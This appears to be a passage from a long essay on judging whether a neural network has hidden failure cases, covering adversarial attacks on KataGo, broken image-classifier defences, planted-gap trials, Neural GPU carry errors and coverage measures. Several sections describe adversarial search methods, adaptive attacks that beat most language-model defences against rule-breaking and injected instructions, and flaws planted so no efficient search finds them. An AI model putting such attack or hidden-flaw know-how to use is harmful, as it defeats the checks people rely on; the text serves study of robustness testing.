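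A GPU-day total also includes wasted effort. In round four, about 420 of the adversary's 1,195 GPU-days went into an unhelpful sequence of practice opponents. The gift adversary spent part of its training learning to drag games out. At one point 59% of its games reached the move limit, and it stopped dragging them out only after Tseng and colleagues scored such games as worse than an ordinary loss.

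Luck can affect a search's success more than compute does. The adversary fine-tuned for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary fine-tuned for 1,098 GPU-days against a series of slightly earlier versions of the December network beat that network in only 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the longer run happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

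Restarting a search from different points is a way to measure how much its result depends on luck. Tseng and colleagues compare six adversaries that all beat their victims at 512 visits. Three still worked well at much higher visit counts and three did not, so a single run seems to have about an even chance of finding an attack that works at those higher counts. If runs were independent, five runs would all fail to find one only about 3% of the time.

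But the outcomes depended on the starting point. Both adversaries that started from the early version, which had not yet discovered rings, failed at high visits, while three of the four that started from a finished cyclic adversary succeeded. Five restarts from the early version might therefore all have failed because of a shared blind spot. The finished adversaries already had a strategy that had beaten a strong version of KataGo. A team attacking a new kind of network has no such strategy to start from, so its search may be weaker than the same method was against KataGo.

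These adversaries could run the victim's network on any position, but none could see its parameters. An attacker who can see the parameters has more information to use, so a failed search without that access is weaker evidence that the network is robust against such an attacker.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

The weakness with large groups remained in 2025. A note from that April on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that one very small network may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are". In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu has suggested that the cause is a shortage of suitable training examples, together with the networks' convolutional layers, each of which combines information only from nearby points.

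In 2026, KataGo released much stronger networks built as transformers, the design behind large language models, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. Tseng and colleagues had already tested whether a transformer, which can connect distant points on the board directly, would remove the weakness. Their transformer played at the level of top professionals when given 32,768 visits, but it lost 78% of games to a fine-tuned cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. Their network was smaller and weaker than the best KataGo networks, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better. Concluding that the new KataGo networks lack the weakness would require a new adaptive search against them.

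Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for such a search. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, had beaten KataGo in July 2026. A Hong Kong newspaper's account, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026), reported that Shin won two games to one. In the deciding game he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The two sides mainly competed for territory in that game, without a fierce fight in the middle, so it does not look like a cyclic attack.

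Three games between strong players provide very little evidence about how a network handles positions that strong players rarely create. KataGo had beaten top-level opponents for years before anyone noticed its trouble with rings of stones. Human experts who copied the adversary's strategy then beat it consistently without a computer's help.

### Broken defences of image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers had been through a similar cycle. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Many attacks choose these changes using the gradient, which measures how the network's output would shift if each pixel changed a little.

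In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that gradients cannot pass through. The networks still gave wrong answers on some inputs, but the standard search, which follows the gradient, could no longer find those inputs. Athalye and colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and used other methods for defences that relied on randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. These defences had weakened the search without removing the errors, so surviving it was almost no evidence that they worked.

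By 2020, people who proposed a defence normally tested it with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen published defences, most of which had gone through such tests. They had no single method that worked on every defence, and instead studied how each one worked and designed an attack to suit it. Calling a search "adaptive" therefore does not show that it was powerful, because it may have missed counterexamples that a more determined attempt to adapt would find.

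Many researchers now use a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack as a minimum test. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of about 74% under these attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The same cycle has begun with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey an intruder's instructions. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

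### Planted gaps

A more direct way to measure power is to run the search on networks with deliberately planted gaps. For the adding network, a colleague could train 20 copies and teach each one wrong answers for a different class of sums, such as sums where a carry passes through two columns. The colleague checks that each copy fails on its own class and is right elsewhere, then gives all the copies to the searchers without revealing the classes. Including some copies without a gap prevents the searchers from assuming there is always something to find.

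Suppose the search finds 18 of the 20 gaps. The best estimate of its power is then 90%, but with only 20 gaps, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A search with 68% power would find 18 or more of the gaps about 2.5% of the time, and one with almost 99% power would find 18 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

The searchers now run the same search on the real network and find nothing. If the prior probability of a gap was 0.5, what they should believe depends on where in the interval the true power lies:

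| Power of the search | Probability of a gap after it fails |
|---|---|
| 68% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If they considered every power from 0 to 100% equally plausible before the trial with planted gaps, the answer averaged over their uncertainty is 12%. This is higher than the 9% for the best estimate because the power could be well below 90% but not much above it. Even finding all 20 gaps would raise the lower end of the interval only to 83%. By the rule of three, the search would have to find every one of about 300 planted gaps to show with 95% confidence that its power is above 99%.

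All this assumes that planted gaps are as hard to find as natural ones, but there are several reasons to expect natural gaps to be harder to find. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to discover and fix the easy exploits, so the ones that remain are those that training missed. Later defences continue this selection. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network formed nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left fewer working forms of the attack.

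The colleague can also plant only the kinds of gap they think of. Before 2022, someone planting weaknesses in a Go program might have tried unusual openings or unfamiliar board sizes, but they probably wouldn't have thought of rings. Searchers who know about the trial also expect to find a gap, so they may keep going through a long stretch without progress, whereas a team attacking a real network may take the same lack of progress as a sign that the network is sound. Including copies without a gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the searchers still know that most copies have one.

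Planted gaps can also be harder to find than natural ones if the person planting them wants to hide them. For example, a colleague could corrupt a single pair of numbers out of the million, and most searches would miss it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can even contain flaws that no efficient search can find. A search's score on planted gaps therefore depends on who planted them and why, so a report should describe the gaps along with the score.

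Natural gaps that somebody has already found are also useful for testing a search method. The June 2022 version of KataGo is public and has the cyclic weakness, so a team can run a new method on that network from scratch and see whether it finds the weakness. A method that fails may not be weak, because it might have settled on an easier weakness instead. Wang and colleagues' search settled on the passing trick and found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked that trick. The test is also likely to overestimate how well the method finds unknown gaps, because it uses only gaps that an earlier search could find.

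## Which inputs did the search reach?

Years of ordinary games did not expose KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, because strong players rarely create such rings. A search cannot find a weakness if it never tries the inputs that trigger it, so we need to know the search's coverage, meaning which kinds of input in the domain it could reach and which it did reach.

Coverage is different from the share of inputs tested. Testing the adding network on every pair of numbers below 500 would take in 250,000 pairs, a quarter of the domain. But none of those pairs would fall in the ripple gap, because their hundreds digits are each at most 4 and so can't sum to 9.

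A far smaller set of tests can be guaranteed to reach the gap. Carrying depends only on whether the digits in each column sum to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10, so three columns give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 kinds of sum. Testing one sum of each kind uses only 0.0027% of the domain and always includes a sum in the gap, such as 457 + 548.

The 27 tests find the gap because whoever chose them understood carrying, and because the network fails on every sum of the missing kind. If it failed on only half of those sums, a single test of that kind would miss the gap half the time. If the network passed 300 tests of each kind, or 8,100 in all, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on its error rate within any one kind.

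### The Neural GPU

Even a huge random sample can miss a whole kind of input, as happened with the Neural GPU. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced this network, which is designed to learn procedures such as long multiplication. It places the symbols of a problem in a grid of numbers, then repeatedly updates each cell according to the cells near it, using the same rule everywhere. Longer problems get more rounds of updates, so they need no extra parameters, and the whole network has only about 30,000.

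Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits (digits that are each 0 or 1). They then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, and it got every bit of every answer right in both addition and multiplication. A more conventional network, trained with the same techniques, got 73% of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100.

The result depended on some selection among trained networks. Each reported figure came from 729 training runs with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of the resulting networks still worked at 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that the network could learn an algorithm for multiplication that "generalizes perfectly, at least as far as we were able to test".

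A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found the errors. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, they trained larger versions of the network. Their adders solved more than 99% of random problems much longer than those in training, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as a failure. But when a problem required a carry through many places in a row, the binary adders typically failed beyond about 20 places, and most of the decimal adders became unreliable after 6.

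Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could be longer than that.

The multiplication errors were stranger. One network correctly answered 2 × 2, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, which doesn't change the value, its answer had a run of nonsense digits in the middle. It also failed on 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 with the zeros, but got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they had zeros in front. If we draw two 100-digit numbers at random, allowing zeros at the start, the chance of getting any of those 100 pairs is one in 10¹⁹⁸.

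Networks trained from different random starting points failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks could remove those errors, but not the failures on long carries, which all the networks shared.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured the length of carry at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Almost all the rest lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. Random tests would hardly distinguish these networks, because a carry passes through eight or more further places in fewer than one in two million sums of two random 100-digit numbers.

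### Why random tests miss long carries

In binary addition, a carry starts wherever both numbers have a 1, which happens at a given place with probability 1/4. It passes through the next place if exactly one of the numbers has a 1 there, which has probability 1/2. So the probability that a carry starts at a given place and then passes through 40 further places is 1/4 × 2⁻⁴⁰. Two 100-bit numbers have at most 100 places where such a carry could start, which gives:

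P(a carry passes through 40 further places) ≤ 100 × 1/4 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

A billion random tests would contain about 0.02 such carries on average, so there is at least a 97% chance that they contain none. But anyone who thinks of testing long carries can produce one by adding 1 to a number whose last 41 bits are all 1.

The same arithmetic explains why testing on 2,000-bit numbers was less demanding than it looks, assuming that Kaiser and Sutskever drew them at random. A carry has 100 times as many places to start when the numbers are 100 times longer, but the probability that it continues through a given number of places halves with each additional place. The longest carry in a typical sum therefore grows by only about seven places, to about nine in 2,000-bit numbers. Carries that long fit easily within the 20-bit numbers used in training.

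A carry through 20 binary places and a carry through 6 decimal places each have a probability of roughly one in a million at any given place. The adders' limits in the two notations therefore correspond to carries of about the same rarity, which suggests that they learned to carry only as far as the carries in their training examples went. Their error rate on random inputs is tiny, so claim A holds. Claim B fails for any domain that includes the long carries, and the position of the limit is good evidence against claim C.

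Some later studies of addition therefore test each kind of carry separately. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) used at least 500 sums for each number of carries in a row. A network that wrote its answers starting from the last digit stayed almost perfectly accurate up to 20 carries in a row, although its training data included no such cases. Accuracy fell to 80% for a network that started from the first digit.

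*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) sorted sums of two three-digit numbers into five kinds and tested language models on 100 of each. The models usually got the hundreds digit right when looking one column to the right was enough to determine the carry, but often got it wrong when they had to look two or more columns ahead. This weakness resembles the ripple gap, and a single average over random sums would partly hide it.

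Testing each kind of input separately also helps to distinguish a network that lacks a rule from one that makes occasional errors in applying it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) compared language models' addition errors with a simple model in which each difficult carry has the same, independent probability of going wrong, and its results suggest that the errors are relatively independent. If the same were true of the network whose accuracy fell to 80% on sums with 20 carries, it would fail at about 1.1% of carries, and it might have the right rule but apply it unreliably.

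The Neural GPU that could carry a digit across 20 places but not 30 does not fit a pattern of independent errors at each place. If its errors were independent, an adder that got 90% of the 20-place carries right would still get about 85% of the 30-place carries right.

### Counting active neurons

For most tasks, we have no rule like carrying that would let us list the kinds of input. Software engineers have therefore tried to measure coverage from inside the network. Testers of ordinary software often record code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run. Code coverage is not informative for a neural network, because the network's code does much the same arithmetic on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran all the code in most of the systems they tested.

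The DeepXplore paper proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. A single input covered less than 10% of the neurons. The paper's program, also called DeepXplore, used gradients to alter images so that they activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, one driving network steered correctly in one image but turned towards the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

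Pei and colleagues illustrated the need for coverage with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. The network mistakes a clown for a car, and ordinary tests miss the error because few pictures activate its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron together. But neuron coverage does not measure combinations. An ordinary face would activate the first neuron and a red car the second, so tests could reach full coverage without including a red nose.

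The adding network could have the same problem. Suppose it has nine neurons, one for each of the three possible conditions in each of the three columns. Together, the sums 111 + 111, 333 + 666 and 555 + 555 activate all nine neurons, but none of these sums is in the ripple gap.

DeepXplore searched directly for disagreements between networks as well as for higher neuron coverage, so its success does not show that coverage helps. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that errors credited to high coverage more likely came from this kind of adversarial search.

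Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying two standard attacks to activate a wider range of neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding errors in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Pushing coverage higher also tended to make the images less natural. They warned against making coverage the goal of a search, though they did not conclude that it is useless. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found several related measures to be poor indicators of how many faults a set of tests would detect.

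Language models give similar results. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. At a low threshold, these inputs activated every neuron they measured in BERT, so coverage was already 100%. Attacks then changed the wording or spelling to produce thousands of inputs that BERT got wrong, but coverage could not rise any further.

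They also compared these errors with similar but harmless changes, such as "Htow" for "How". Across seven measures of coverage and several models, adding the errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless changes. The measures responded mainly to new inputs, whether or not the model got them wrong. They detected variety better, usually rising when a set of tests became more diverse.

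NLC, a more elaborate measure, uses the variance of neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring tests that reduce the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Low coverage can still be a sign that a set of tests is narrow, but a score of 100% is much weaker evidence that the tests reached the inputs the network gets wrong.

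### Combinations of features

If failures come from unusual combinations of conditions, we can try to test the combinations directly. For the adding network, nine well-chosen sums cover every pair of conditions in any two columns. They can still miss the ripple gap, which requires particular conditions in all three columns at once. Covering every combination of three takes all 27 tests.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that failures usually need only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) studied 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier findings. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. No failure reviewed in any system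 needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the American standards agency where Kuhn works, reports that later studies of thousands of failures found the same limit in all or nearly all cases.

A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of settings. A single test includes thousands of combinations of four settings, so about 20,000 tests might cover every combination of four. If no failure required more than four particular settings, these tests would be as good as testing all 10²⁰ combinations.

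However, Kuhn and colleagues warn that nobody can know in advance how many conditions it takes to make a system fail. When an input has many possible values, testers also have to group them and assume that the system treats every value in a group alike. The padded 2 × 2 shows how risky this assumption is for networks, since few people would think to group it separately from 2 × 2.

The evidence also comes from failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needed 15 conditions at once would rarely happen, so error reports would rarely include it. Such reports could miss failures on long carries, for example. For a carry to start at a given place and pass through 40 more, 41 places must each be in a particular condition. Each place has three possible conditions (no 1s, one or two), so covering every combination would take at least 3⁴¹ tests, or about 4 × 10¹⁹.

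*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid feature combinations of a given size that appear in a set of inputs. For images, the features are hard to choose. One method, Input Domain Coverage, trains a second network to describe images with a short list of features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests contain. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults, which makes it more promising than counting activated neurons. It still covers only features that the second network has learned to represent.

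Other methods count combinations of neurons, which would catch the clown with the red nose. But *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that large networks can have so many combinations that this takes a great deal of computation.

### Are small inputs enough?

According to the small-scope hypothesis, most faults show up on some small input, so testing every small input will find most of them. Some tools for checking software designs rely on this and try every case with, say, at most five objects of each type.

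*Etna* (2026) describes a platform for comparing tools that test programs on random inputs. In its experiments with search trees, which keep data in sorted order, small trees were generally enough to expose planted bugs, and larger trees did significantly worse on some tasks. Some bugs appear only when two inputs are related in a particular way. If a tool draws the inputs independently, making them larger can make that relation less likely.

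The hypothesis can also work for networks, provided the small inputs contain every kind of step. In *NCPU* (2026), networks trained to add numbers of three or more bits got at least 98% of the bits right on every longer length tested, up to eight bits. Training on two-bit numbers was not enough, because a two-bit sum has no middle place for a carry to pass through.

The Neural GPU looked like an ideal case for the hypothesis because it uses the same rule at every place and in every round. A typical binary adder could correctly add all 1,048,576 pairs of 10-bit numbers and still fail on long carries. A carry through more than 20 places needs numbers of more than 20 bits, and there are already over four trillion pairs of 21-bit numbers. In the padded multiplications, the values were as small as possible, and the length of the input caused the failure.

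Evidence for the hypothesis from known bugs has the same bias as the error reports, because people are less likely to have found bugs that appear only on large inputs. Small inputs are a good place to start testing a network because testing all of them takes little compute. Passing those tests is stronger evidence about larger inputs if there is an independent reason to think that larger inputs require no new kind of step.

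### Errors that nobody notices

A faulty checker can hide a whole gap. Suppose the adding network's checker has room for only three digits of the correct sum. For 457 + 548, it stores 1005 as 005, which matches the network's wrong output. The search could run all 4,500 sums in the ripple gap and still report no counterexample.

An error can also disappear inside a program before it reaches the output. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 programs that AI agents had written to speed up neural-network calculations on graphics chips. All of them had passed automated tests that compared each program's output with that of a trusted version on random inputs, but the paper found that 600 of them (8.6%) were wrong.

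In one program, a loop stopped one step too early, so it added only 32 of 64 numbers. The faulty loop ran in every test. Its total then went into the GELU function, whose output is almost zero for any strongly negative number. On the random test inputs, the 32 numbers typically summed to between −10 and −4, and the full total was even lower, so GELU's output was almost zero for both. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the correct and faulty programs never differed by more than 0.0005, and the tests allowed differences of less than 0.01.

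More tests of the same sort would hardly have helped, because the difference was noticeable only when the partial total was above about −2.7, and in the simulation that total never exceeded −3.7. To find such errors, Biberstein and colleagues took one output position at a time, wrote formulas for what each program computes there, and had a solver search for an input that made the results differ. The solver found 97.3% of the bugs in the 600 faulty programs within two minutes. On inputs like those in the tests, the program with the short loop is accurate enough to satisfy claim A, but claim B is false if the domain includes every possible input.

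Many tasks have no trusted version to compare with, so DeepXplore compared several networks and treated a disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. This avoids labeling every image by hand, but it misses any error that all the networks share. Shared errors were more common than expected among Knight and Leveson's programs.

Searchers can test the checker by giving it wrong answers on purpose and counting how many it rejects, much as they test a search with planted gaps. The wrong answers have to include the kinds of error that a real gap would produce. For 457 + 548, which is 1005, a checker that keeps only the last three digits would reject 006 but accept 005.

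## How likely was a hidden gap before the search?

To estimate the prior probability that a particular network has a gap, we have to rely on its training data, the difficulty of the rule it needs to learn, its design, and the record of similar networks.

Gaps are most likely in cases that are rare in the training data. If the adding network trained on 10,000 random pairs, about 45 of them were sums with the long ripple, so training could correct some errors on such sums. If it trained on the sales of a shop whose prices are all below 100, its training data contained no such sums, and a gap there would not be surprising.

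A hidden gap is also more likely if a network can do well in training without the correct rule. Suppose an easy rule gives the right answer in 99.9% of the training examples, and the correct rule is much harder to learn. Switching to the correct rule would fix only one answer in a thousand, so the network may never learn it.

Some networks cannot compute the correct rule for large inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies transformers that must determine which points in a graph are connected by a chain of links. A simplified transformer with L layers can run a correct algorithm as long as connected points are at most 3^L links apart, which is 27 links for three layers. If most training examples are within this limit, training removes a competing heuristic because it marks some unconnected points as connected. If many examples contain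 longer connections, the algorithm fails on them and the heuristic survives. Too many hard training examples can therefore cause a gap, as can too few.

### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones seems to have several of these causes. In Go, a liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones, and a group with more than one liberty is safe from immediate capture. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points, so the network has to count a large group's liberties step by step across the board.

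In a 2023 online comment, KataGo's developer David Wu suggested how the network might count a group's liberties. In a row of stones running from west to east, the network would add each stone's own liberties to the count arriving from the east and pass the sum to the west. If the count from the east is 3 and the stone has 1 liberty of its own, the network would pass on 4. It would do the same in the other direction. At any stone, the two incoming counts plus the stone's own liberties would give the total for the whole group. This would also work for groups that branch like a tree, because only one path connects any two stones, so each liberty arrives once.

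In a ring, the counts never reach an end, so they keep adding the same liberties. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties, each touching a single stone, the count travelling in one direction reaches 3 after one full lap of 20 steps. After 40 steps it reaches 6, and so does the count travelling the other way. A stone with no liberties of its own then gets a total of 12, so a group in serious danger looks very safe. To prevent this, the messages would also have to include where each liberty came from, which would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

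The network handles small rings without trouble because they appear constantly and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so by his estimate the simple count works in more than 99.9%. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Wu was over 70% confident that convolution and scarce data are the main reason for the weakness, even if some details of his account are wrong.

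### Does the evidence fit?

The best evidence that the ring itself matters is that KataGo's error went away when Wu edited positions so that the outer group no longer joined up with itself but the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes, such as swapping the colour of a single stone. These changes didn't affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited boards very differently.

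They also compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. A few channels in the 26th layer, each with one value for every point on the board, changed sharply when the ring broke. When they made a similar swap in a position where the ring was already broken, those channels showed no unusual change.

This is strong evidence that the ring causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, since any fault in handling rings could produce the same results. Wang and colleagues also report that KataGo receives liberty counts from a hand-written program as an extra input, so a miscount of the present liberties is hard to explain. But the network may still have to judge how many liberties a group will have several moves later. In two samples of lost games, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came on average about six and eight moves before the ring was captured.

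Other programs have the same weakness. Wu tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which also use convolutional networks, and all three badly misjudged them. That fits his account, but these programs also learned by self-play, so the weakness could come from the network's design or from the way it was trained.

The effect of extra training supports the part of the account about scarce data. Wu added ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games, and within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically for many of those positions. Some of his examples showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, so the network could not do well by assuming that every ring would be captured. But the retrained networks still lost to new kinds of ring, so they had not learned a general rule.

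Evidence from transformers counts against convolution as the sole cause. Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play, and it also lost to ring attacks and misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions.

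But the weakness doesn't require self-play either. Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and in the other, transformer blocks replaced three of the ten convolutional blocks. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions with rings. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

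Ju and colleagues also tested how well both networks predicted who would own each point on the board, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0 would give an error of about 1, so the convolutional network was confidently wrong, while the mixed one did about as well on average as always predicting 0. The adversary had trained against neither network, so an adversary trained against the mixed one might do better than 24%.

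Convolution probably makes the weakness worse, but a network can have it without convolution or without self-play. These networks do all seem to have trained on games with very few large rings, so scarce data is the better supported half of Wu's explanation.

### Nim and the parity rule

In Go, an easy rule gave almost the right answers. The game of Nim is different, because nothing short of the full rule works well. Players take turns removing counters from heaps, as many as they like from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the best move, we write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column:

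| Heap size | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the winning moves make every count even. Here, taking the whole heap of 9 leaves column counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so it wins.

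A number's parity is whether it is odd or even. Changing a single digit reverses the parity of its column, so a player who can't see one small part of the board may have no idea who is winning. In Go, a player who can see most of the board usually has a fair idea of who is ahead.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program to play Nim by self-play, combining a network with a tree search as KataGo does. The network was an LSTM, a type that reads its input one symbol at a time. They used boards with five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5 and so on. Because the correct answer is known for every position, they could check how well the network told winning positions from losing ones:

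| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than chance, and its moves were only slightly better than random. Yet the seven-heap program kept getting better at beating its earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis explain this by distinguishing a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Suppose a board has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A champion only needs to know to take both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one heap of 1, and the champion is certain to take the last. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of 2 is still there and some heaps of 1 are gone, which depends on whether the number of heaps of 1 left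 is odd or even.

The five-heap network gave 98% probability to the winning move at the start of the game. In a later position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move was to take 7 from the last heap, but the network gave 97% to taking 8. The tree search still hadn't found the winning move after four million simulations.

Two control experiments help locate the problem. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, the tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their moves were right about twice as often as the network's. So the search and self-play produced useful examples, but the network failed to generalise from them. In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

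The second control mainly shows that the training set-up works, because taking one counter at a time is easier than Nim in almost every way. The tables were tested only on the smallest board. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every design, and that an LSTM depends on the order of the heaps even though that order doesn't matter in Nim. Their result is good evidence that this kind of network struggles with parity, but it doesn't prove that self-play can't master the game.

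They found a related weakness in Leela Chess Zero, a far stronger and more extensively trained program. Its network gave 50% probability to a losing pawn move in a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. A tree search of only a few positions corrected this mistake.

A rule like parity raises the prior probability of a gap, but the gap may not stay hidden for long. Random positions quickly reveal the gap in the seven-heap network. Testing is more likely to miss a gap like KataGo's, because the easy rule gives the right answer almost everywhere.

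### Does training favour the correct rule?

There is also a case for a lower prior, because networks seem to favour simple rules. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for a yes-or-no answer, and almost all of them look random. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that untrained networks with random parameters were biased towards simple rules, according to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this bias is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated rules. Some small networks trained on modular addition first memorise their examples and only much later switch to a general rule.

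This makes some gaps unlikely. A network that gets every sum right except 457 + 548 has, in effect, a general rule plus an exception. Ordinary training data wouldn't teach it the exception, and a preference for simplicity makes it less likely to learn one. We can give such an error a low prior unless somebody planted it.

But a simple rule can be wrong. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity improves generalisation only if the data also follow a rule that is simple in a similar sense. Even then, the bias may not be enough when the important cases are rare. For example, counting liberties along a tree is simpler than counting them correctly around a ring, and the two methods agree on almost every training game, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong method.

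Whether a rule is simple also depends on the network. People can state the rule for Nim in a sentence or two, yet Zhou and Riis's network could not learn it. In addition, one rule covers every carry, so an adding network that can represent that rule would not be simpler if it left out the long ripple. If the network instead stores the six carry conditions separately, dropping the last one makes it simpler and causes errors on only 0.45% of random sums.

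Simplicity bias should therefore lower our prior for arbitrary exceptions much more than for gaps where an easier rule is almost always right.

### Which networks should we compare it with?

We can set a prior from experience by choosing a reference class, a group of similar networks, and counting how many had gaps. The result depends heavily on which group we choose. Wu and Tseng et al. together name eight Go programs that misjudge rings or lose to ring attacks: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo, Sai, Golaxy, FineArt and the transformer. If we count these as independent cases and treat every possible rate of the weakness as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next such program has it is 9/10. But most of the eight were probably built in much the same way, so they provide less evidence than unrelated programs would.

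A better comparison for an adding network is Price and colleagues' 1,121 decimal adders, 94% of which began to fail on carries of seven to nine digits. Their failure rate is a good guide to another adder with the same design and training, but not to one with a different design.

The choice of prior can matter as much as the search itself. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding a gap if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a gap is 47% with a prior of 90%, but only about 1% with a prior of 10%.

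Published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, which makes gaps look more common than they are. On the other hand, a network can look sound simply because nobody has attacked it. A fairer estimate would come from choosing the networks first, attacking all of them and reporting every result.

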